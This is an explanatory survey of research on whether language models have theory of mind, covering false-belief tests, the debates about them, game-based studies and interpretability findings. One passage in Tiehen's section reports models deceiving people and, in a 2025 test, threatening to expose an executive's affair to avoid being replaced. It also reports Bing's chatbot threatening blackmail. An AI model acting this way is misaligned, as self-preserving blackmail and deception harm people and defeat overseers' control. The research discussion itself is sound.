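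A pass can be stronger evidence of theory of mind in a child than in a model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of children and models with theory of mind pass, and that before the test we think any given child or model is 50% likely to have it. If 10% of children without theory of mind would also pass, a pass raises our estimate for a child to 90%. If 60% of models without it would also pass, a pass raises our estimate for a model only to 60%. Ullman expects such a difference because children get orders of magnitude less language than models do and are probably built differently. Controls and new stories are meant to reduce the share of models that pass without theory of mind.

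When a child passes, a psychologist can also make a fair guess about the child's other abilities, because children have similar brains and broadly similar experiences, and so their abilities tend to develop in a similar order. That guess is riskier with models. GPT-5.1, for example, did much better on stories about hidden emotions than on the See-Know Task, which children master first.

The contrast between people and machines is a matter of degree, since adults who do well on one theory-of-mind task don't always do well on another. Kosinski's two kinds of task are both about false beliefs, so the near-perfect correlation between them is little evidence of what else a model can do.

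### Three meanings of "has theory of mind"

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity. They describe theory of mind as a step from an action that someone observes, *A*, to the mental state behind it, *M*. Call the computation that makes this step in people *f*, and use *M*′ and *f*′ for a model's answer and its computation. "The model has theory of mind" can then mean three things:

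| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Same answers | The model attributes the same mental states as people do (*M*′ = *M*) |
| Same computation | It also gets from action to mental state in the same way (*f*′ = *f*) |
| A computation built like a theory | That shared way uses a model of how mental states cause actions, and reasons backwards from the action |

Each claim includes the one above it. To see what reasoning backwards involves, imagine watching Sally walk to the basket when you know that she wants her marble. Your theory is that she would go to the basket 95% of the time if she believed the marble was there, and 5% of the time if she believed it was in the box. If you thought the two beliefs equally likely beforehand, the probability that she believes it is in the basket is now

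(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 95%.

Someone who had only noticed that people usually walk towards where they think an object is would give the same answer, without having a theory of why people do this.

Most favourable verdicts on language models concern their answers. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, compared five models with adults on questions about what one person thinks another believes, nested through several levels. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and outscored adults at six levels, by 93% to 82% according to Tiehen. Some writers treat a score as a direct measure of theory of mind. *Making sense of transformer success* interprets Kosinski's results as showing that GPT-3.5 has the theory of mind of a three-year-old and GPT-4 that of a seven-year-old.

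The unfavourable verdicts mostly concern how the models compute their answers. Ullman's answer to whether theory of mind had emerged was "Probably not", because he inferred from GPT-3.5's mistakes that it had reached its right answers in some other way. In *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) find that GPT-4 performs much as people do but that its internal process is fundamentally different, and they call what it has "artificial theory of mind". Street and colleagues could accept both findings without revising their own results.

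For some uses, the answers matter most. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), on using chatbots to assess people's psychology, accepts their practical ability as a reasonable starting point. It also warns that structured tests may make the models' social reasoning look more robust than it is.

The verdicts don't divide quite as neatly as Hu and colleagues suggest. GPT-3.5's answer that Sam would expect chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn probably differs from most people's, so it also counts against the claim that the model gives the same answers as people. Whether that claim holds depends on which stories it covers. A shortcut might be enough to match people on 40 stories that follow two patterns, but a model would probably need some general method to keep matching them on every story that anyone could write.

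Hu and colleagues want research to focus on the computation behind theory of mind, because nobody can list all the behaviour it makes possible, just as nobody can list every multiplication problem. They recommend tests designed around a proposed computation, such as AGENT. A model might train on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The tester then shows it a character who can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. The scenes look different, but a model that has learned that people avoid needless effort should handle both. A model could still pass such a test using a different computation from the one people use, so a pass is indirect evidence about the computation.

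### The case for judging by behaviour

Kosinski cites Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett for the view that behaviour is all we can go on when deciding whether another person, an animal or a computer thinks. Turing remarked that people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than keep arguing about whether others do. Psychologists accept a four-year-old's pass on the Sally-Anne task without examining the child's brain, so it can seem unfair to demand more from a machine.

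Ullman answers that a short test is sufficient for a child because we already have good reason to think that other people's minds work roughly like our own. We have much less background knowledge of this kind about language models.

Kosinski also argues, following Turing, that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. A machine that only behaves that way could still give good advice, settle a quarrel or manipulate someone. The argument seems right where the machine's behaviour has proved reliable. In new situations, a shortcut is more likely to fail than a general method, so it would help to know how the machine gets its answers.

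Another objection is that requiring a machine to work as people do is anthropocentric. Kosinski compares theory of mind to wings, which insects, birds and mammals developed independently. He uses the comparison to suggest that AI may have developed mechanisms similar to the brain's. It also supports the weaker claim that different mechanisms can serve the same function, since insects fly with wings that have no bones or feathers.

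The requirement is also hard to apply. Psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others believe, so there is no settled *f* to compare a model with. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what "the same" would mean when one description is of activity spread across a network and the other is of a symbolic procedure. Kosinski said in an interview with Dolan (*Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, 2025) that sceptics who dismiss models as "mere" pattern recognition could say the same of human intelligence.

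Part of this complaint goes away if we ask for a general method instead of a human one. A pocket calculator can multiply even though it works in binary, unlike a schoolchild. A multiplication table falls short because it covers only the products it lists. By the same standard, a model would have theory of mind if it could reliably work out what others believe in unfamiliar situations, even if no person did it that way. Researchers who use language models to study the human mind also need the model to work it out the way people do, because that process is what they are studying.

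### The letter to PNAS

In a July 2025 letter in PNAS, Pang and colleagues argue that it may be too early to credit language models with theory of mind. They recommend the approach used in research on animals and children, where researchers have developed increasingly careful ways to exclude simpler explanations and have built their case from several kinds of evidence. They mention Morgan's canon but concede that it may lack justification. One simpler explanation they want tested is associative learning, the linking of things that regularly occur together, which even simple electronic circuits can do.

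Pang and colleagues think developers probably trained or engineered the newer models specifically for theory-of-mind tasks, because performance jumped so suddenly. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) says instead that nobody designed or trained these models specifically for such tests. The paper also expresses doubt that standard tests reveal theory of mind, but says general rebuttals "sell the story a bit short", because some aspects of the ability can emerge in people as they learn language. Neither side offers evidence from a developer. Kosinski's joint scoring also makes the jump look larger than it is, because it magnifies small differences between models.

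According to Pang and colleagues, a model trained on false-belief tasks would tend to attribute a false belief to a character whenever a story resembled the test, even if, for example, the container was transparent and the character could see what was inside. They would treat that mistake as a sign of explicit training, but the experiments with altered stories showed that it can have other causes.

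They also propose checking whether older models improve greatly through training alone, without tuning of the model. If so, patterns in the training data could account for the performance. But that result would not settle the dispute, because Kosinski himself thinks models may acquire theory of mind from patterns in what people write.

Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply. In his paper, he argues that no study can prove that a model *lacks* theory of mind, because a statistical test can only reject the hypothesis of no ability or fail to reject it. If we accept that, and also require every simpler explanation to be excluded before we say a model has theory of mind, we can never decide either way. Psychologists haven't excluded every simpler explanation for children either, as the dispute over Fabricius's three boxes shows. It makes more sense to ask how probable each explanation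 is. The letter's request for converging evidence is therefore its more useful part, since a shortcut that works on one kind of test is less likely to work on several unrelated kinds.

### Tiehen's argument from causation

Tiehen goes further than Pang and colleagues and argues that standard language models cannot have theory of mind at all. His argument relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect:

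1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone, unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
2. Standard language models learn only from statistical associations and start with no such assumptions.
3. They therefore don't understand causes.
4. Theory of mind is a theory about what mental states cause and what causes them, so anything that doesn't understand causes can't have it.

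To illustrate the first premise, Tiehen uses church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the local church had prayed for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers worked. Long droughts made people pray, and droughts there also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but it doesn't follow that P(rain | do(prayer)) is also higher. The "do" means that somebody intervenes and prays, whatever the weather has been like. The records alone are consistent both with prayer bringing rain and with drought leading to both prayer and rain.

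To explain how models pass the tests, Tiehen suggests that they learn how *words* for mental states go together, which requires no theory of the states themselves. A child who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". This explanation is possible but hard to test with stories, because almost any correct written answer could result from some association between words, and Tiehen doesn't say which answers could not.

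The second premise is the weakest. The Murcia records list prayers and rainfall, but a language model may also be trained on the economists' paper, which explains that drought caused both. People often write about causes, and about what happened when they tried something. Pearl's result is about learning causes from associations between the events themselves, and applying it to text by people who already understand the causes takes a further argument. Developers also train chatbots by rewarding better answers. The chatbot's own output then affects what happens next, which is closer to intervening than to reading old records. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only which sentences about causes tend to follow which others, but whether that can amount to understanding is what is in dispute.

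He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with Pearl about language models, and says he assumes Pearl's view to see what follows from it. He does the same with the view that people use a theory of minds, and sets aside the possibility that they simulate one another. If people simulate one another, the fourth step needs a different defence.

Tiehen also argues that theory of mind is so useful that a model which had it should constantly use it to persuade, threaten, plead and bargain, not only when a psychologist tests it. He finds little sign of this. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing further and had no clear goal. Tiehen accepts that if models regularly lied or threatened blackmail to achieve a goal, that would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any test score.

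There is now more evidence of that kind. Tiehen mentions in a footnote a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues which, taken at face value, shows language models trying to deceive people. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, acting as email assistants at a made-up company, had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. As with the test stories, a model might be following a familiar plot, because novels and films are full of machines that blackmail people. But if Tiehen counts such cases as evidence, he can't also be certain of his causal argument, because its premises imply that no standard language model has theory of mind, however it behaves.

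## Evidence beyond answers to stories

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of written answers to questions about stories. Researchers have also studied whether a model's judgements about minds are consistent with each other, whether it acts on what it can infer about others, and what happens inside it when it answers.

### Whether the judgements fit together

Someone with a theory of how minds work can predict actions from beliefs and desires, and infer beliefs and desires from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences come from a single such theory. They looked for coherence (predictions combine beliefs, desires and effort systematically), abstractness (the same principles apply in different settings) and consistency (predictions agree with inferences made in the opposite direction).

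In the test of coherence, a character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives Jason's beliefs about the two containers, his tastes and the real contents, and asks which container he would open. These details can be combined in 243 ways. Under a simple set of rules, the human-like answer is that Jason opens the box unless he thinks that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something better.

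GPT-4o agreed with these rules 87% of the time, but always answering "the box" would have given 85% agreement. Still, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o predicted Jason would go to the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where the rules predict this, and in only 29 of the other 207. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind.

GPT-4o did worse on the test of abstractness, which replaced the fruit with films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each film is action, romance or both. Waiting for the later film corresponds to crossing the room, so the answers should match the earlier ones case by case. GPT-4o's agreement with the rules fell to 60%. It had the character wait in all 36 cases where the rules do. All its errors were among the other 207 cases, where it had the character wait in 97.

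Some of those 97 answers may be defensible. Someone who hates romance might sensibly wait for a pure action film, because they can't watch only the action half of an action romance the way Jason can take just an apple from a box of mixed fruit. Someone who likes both genres might also wait for a film that combines them. These situations account for only 36 of the 207 cases, so they can't justify most of the 97 answers.

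To test consistency, the researchers told GPT-4o what the character did and asked what he believed, what he liked, or both. They then checked whether GPT-4o, given the mental state it had inferred, would have predicted the action. If its inferences were unrelated to the action, it would pass this check roughly half the time.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and film answers | Passed the check, fruit | Passed the check, films |
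|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | – | – |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 58% | 83% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 56% | 89% |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract or consistent theory of mind. The fruit results support this better than the film results, where most of GPT-4o's inferences did lead back to the action. The last row comes from only 18 prompts per setting, so 56% is 10 right answers and 89% is 16.

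They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and predicted that other models would do similarly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models it tested are highly coherent about their own beliefs. For each case, a single estimate of what the model believed was enough to reconstruct its responses to 16 prompts, with accuracy scores above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a model could be coherent about its own beliefs and incoherent about Jason's, so someone would have to rerun the fruit and film tests on newer models to see how they do.

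Critics can object that a coherence test presupposes a particular theory of human minds. As Muchovej and colleagues say, a model could pass their consistency check with a theory quite unlike ours. But they still assume that theory of mind is a theory, which psychologists who think we simulate one another would dispute. Their rules also assume that people avoid effort and delay in the same way. They compared GPT-4o's answers with those rules, not with people's answers. People might also contradict themselves over hundreds of questions about fruit and films, so their scores would show how much consistency it is fair to expect from a model.

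### Predicting a player and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. The tests don't measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. We expect a person who can predict an opponent's next move to use the prediction, but a language model may not.

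The researchers' simplest example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point per round. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between what the best strategy would have earned and what the model earned. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, so their regret is 1 per round. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to predict the opponent's next move.

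| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. These models are old, and Llama 3 did better, so the size of the gap between prediction and play is out of date. The separate prompts may partly explain the gap, since the prompt for choosing a move did not include the model's prediction. Other researchers have found that asking a model to predict its partner's move first can improve coordination.

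The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. The best player was a program that records which moves followed which and what they earned, and nobody would say it has any idea what its opponent believes. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they use "theory of mind" to mean a kind of behaviour, whatever produces it. On the definition most psychologists use, success in a game is evidence of theory of mind only if doing well requires considering the opponent's beliefs.

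Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used opponents that do have something like beliefs. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two options in each of 50 rounds. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the opponents are programs that estimate how likely the model being tested is to choose each option and act on that estimate. Because the researchers know each program's estimate in every round, they can score a model separately on its winnings, its predictions of the opponent's moves, and its reports of the opponent's estimate.

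A model can get better at winning the game without accurately reporting what its opponent expects. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of earlier games, and it won more in both roles against one of the more sophisticated opponents. But its reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. In a test of 54 decisions, the share in which it made the best available choice rose from 67% to 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent expected. When it had to work out the opponent's expectation from the record of play, its typical error was about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for always guessing 50%. So GPT-5.4 could use a belief much better than it could infer one. But inferring a program's changing probabilities from a list of moves is a statistical problem, and a model that fails at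 it might still understand that Sally didn't see the marble move.

### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published in July 2026, two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, base the game on Schelling points, which are options that people converge on because each expects the others to find them obvious. Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a baker and the other a gardener, and the list is "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

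| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Herbs" | It suits both of them |
| The baker knows about the gardener, but not the reverse | "Spade" | The gardener can't know that "oven" or "herbs" would suit the baker |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Time" | It favours neither profession |

The prompts also tell both players who knows what, so the gardener can expect the baker to choose "spade". The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass the first condition just by picking words associated with the professions it has been told about. Such a model would tend to fail the other conditions.

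The study tested 14 models on ten lists of words, with three conditions and three styles of prompt, for a total of 90 games per model. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word once in 16 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading model in the study, succeeded in nearly every game in the first two conditions. Most of the others succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second. The player who knew more usually made the mistake. For example, a baker would choose "oven" or "herbs" although the gardener had no reason to choose either. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless they were prompted to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty without that instruction.

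The game provides better evidence than another false-belief story, because it does not follow the Sally-Anne plot and no single rule can win in all three conditions. But each score, for one condition and one prompt style, comes from only ten games. If a model succeeds in three of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%.

The third condition is also open to dispute. The players see the words in random order and aren't told how the researchers chose them, so "time" may not be an obvious choice. People might also fail to agree on it, but the researchers didn't test any. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also wrote the word lists and judged the models' reasoning. Its choice of word for a gardener may have matched the lists partly because it wrote them. That can't explain why other models so often ignored what their partner knew, but it is a reason to repeat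 the test with lists from another source.

### Giving a character a false belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task, so that the model has to bring about a character's belief instead of reading about one. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's state, but it can't talk to anyone. To make Liam wrongly believe that a report is in the drawer, for example, it could bring him into the room, put the report in the drawer, send him out, and then move the report. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some require several beliefs at once.

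There were 120 goals, each set in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. The researchers also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, with a story in which the goal had already been achieved. In both versions, a model had to get every part right. The table gives the scores on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
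|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The first four models scored close together on the questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead, but GPT-5 did far better than the other three when they had to act. GPT-5 also succeeded by acting in 74 of the 102 tasks where it failed the questions, so those failures were a poor guide to what it could do. One possible reason is that a model that acts can choose the simplest way to reach the goal, while a model that answers questions has to follow the story it is given.

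Forty people did the same tasks, 15 each, by dragging and clicking on a screen. On the false-belief tasks, they did better than every model except GPT-5, though their scores were not significantly different from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers had first excluded people who failed two easy tasks, in case they had misunderstood the interface, so the comparison may somewhat overstate how well people do.

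Slater and colleagues also report that the models' scores depended more on the setting than people's did, and they suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5. Its scores on the false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across the five settings. With 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce about that much spread.

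The main objection to tests like this one is that they require planning skill as well as theory of mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have predicted each character's beliefs correctly and still have made mistakes in a long sequence of moves. Planning is an auxiliary demand, like those in the altered stories, and the question-and-answer versions help to separate it from theory of mind. In 238 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly but failed when it had to act, so at least some of those failures probably came from planning.

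A success can also be interpreted in more than one way. The steps for deceiving Liam are those of the Sally-Anne story, so a model could reproduce them from memory. The goals that combine several beliefs are harder to reach this way. Another limitation is that the characters always obey and never draw their own conclusions, whereas a real Liam might wonder why someone had sent him out of the room.

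### Finding a belief inside a model

Games still show only what a model does. To study how it produces that behavior, researchers examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They can train a probe, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from these numbers. If a probe can identify what Sally believes, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it to answer.

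*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example of this difference, although it concerns a model's own decisions and not its view of other minds. A probe could estimate fairly well how settled the model was on its next action. But when the researchers altered the model's activity to push it towards a particular action, it chose that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random alteration of the same size. They had no alteration known to work on this model, so the low rate may be partly due to the method.

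Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its answer changes as predicted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early study by Zhu and colleagues (2024) of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes could decode what the main character of a false-belief story believed separately from what was true. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' scores, even on tasks not used to train the probes.

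A change in the score can be hard to interpret. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) altered the activity of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes showed more activity related to emotion and less related to analysis, and they suggest that such models succeed at theory of mind through emotional understanding. But questions in this test set, BigToM, normally offer two answers, so 46.7% would still be below the 50% expected from guessing. The alteration may only have weakened a tendency to choose the wrong option.

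### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to work out the steps a model takes to find its answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla fills her container first and the drinks are different, so the answer is tea. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on both stories and copied its activity at the last token of the second prompt into the same place in the first.

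The result depended on the layer. When the researchers copied the activity from a late layer, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already found its answer. When they copied it from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. They had predicted this. On their account, the activity at that stage contains a pointer, roughly "the drink that was mentioned first", and not yet the name of a drink. In the first story, that drink is beer.

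Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. As the model reads, it marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the character's and object's marks with the drink. When it reaches the question, it looks back to find which drink goes with Carla and the cup, then looks back again to get the word for that drink.

Another lookback concerns what the characters can see. Some stories say that Bob can observe Carla's actions, while others say that he can't, so the right answer about her cup is "unknown". When the researchers copied the model's activity from a story in which he can see her into one in which he can't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In the middle layers, this worked only if they copied the activity for both the sentence about what Bob can see and the question, which fits the idea that the model uses one to look up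 the other.

The prediction about "beer" makes this unusually good evidence of how a model reaches an answer. The researchers found similar results in two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and report that the mechanism also works on BigToM. But each main experiment used 80 simple stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the experiments don't explain its mistakes. In stories like Bob and Carla's, a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, and nobody has a false belief. Much of the mechanism would also work for remembering who ordered which drink, and the lookback that deals with seeing is the part most specific to theory of mind.

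### Belief and reality in the same sentence

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* extended this work in July 2026 to cases where a belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The study found two separate mechanisms, one of which, called a slot, holds a colour. Altering the slot changes the model's answer about the real colour almost as much as its answer about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't keep belief and reality separate.

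The other mechanism, the router, operates where the question is asked and selects which colour to report. To test it, the researchers copied a small part of the model's activity from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The model switched from reporting the cup's true colour to reporting the colour Anna believed it was. If the researchers had copied a colour, the model would have named the colour from the other sentence. The switch happened in every test case, in models from three families.

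Copying activity into a model might force it to do something it wouldn't normally do, so the researchers also removed the router's contribution while the model was answering as usual. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the router to answer these questions.

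The slot also supports the warning about probes. In one model, a probe of the activity at the colour word distinguished colours that belonged to a belief from colours that belonged to reality with perfect accuracy. From that result alone, someone might have concluded that the model kept belief and reality apart at that word.

The study also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief 99% of the time. The same slot held the inferred colour, so the model seems to use much of the same mechanism for inferred and stated beliefs.

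### How far the internal findings go

Similar results have appeared in other small models. *Mechanist* (2026) found "belief heads" in two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and then in OLMo. Heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. As training went on, disabling certain heads increasingly impaired the model's ability to answer questions about what someone else believes.

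Of the studies described here, only these examine a model's computation directly. They make it hard to argue that every right answer comes from a memorised plot, at least for these models and these sentences. They also bear on the claim that a model computes beliefs as people do, but they don't establish it, because nobody has a comparable account of the steps in a human brain.

The main objection is that the findings cover few models and few tasks. The work on slots and routers used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three templates and a few colours. It didn't test whether the model uses Anna's belief to predict what she will do, and such prediction is half of what theory of mind means. Its results on beliefs about beliefs are preliminary. Researchers outside the companies also can't examine the leading closed chatbots this way, because the method requires access to a model's activations.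 Larger models might use the same mechanisms, and results from Llama-3.1-405B are some evidence that they do, but a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers may also work through a story in other ways.

The same methods could help explain failures. After rewording a story, Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did not use the fact that Anna could see into a transparent container to infer what she knew. In an open model that makes the same mistake, researchers could check whether the lookback for seeing works when the story says that Anna can observe the contents but fails when it says only that the container is transparent. They could then copy the model's activity on the first story into its run on the second. If the model then answered correctly, it would have been failing to work out what Anna can see, rather than failing to use that to work out what she believes.
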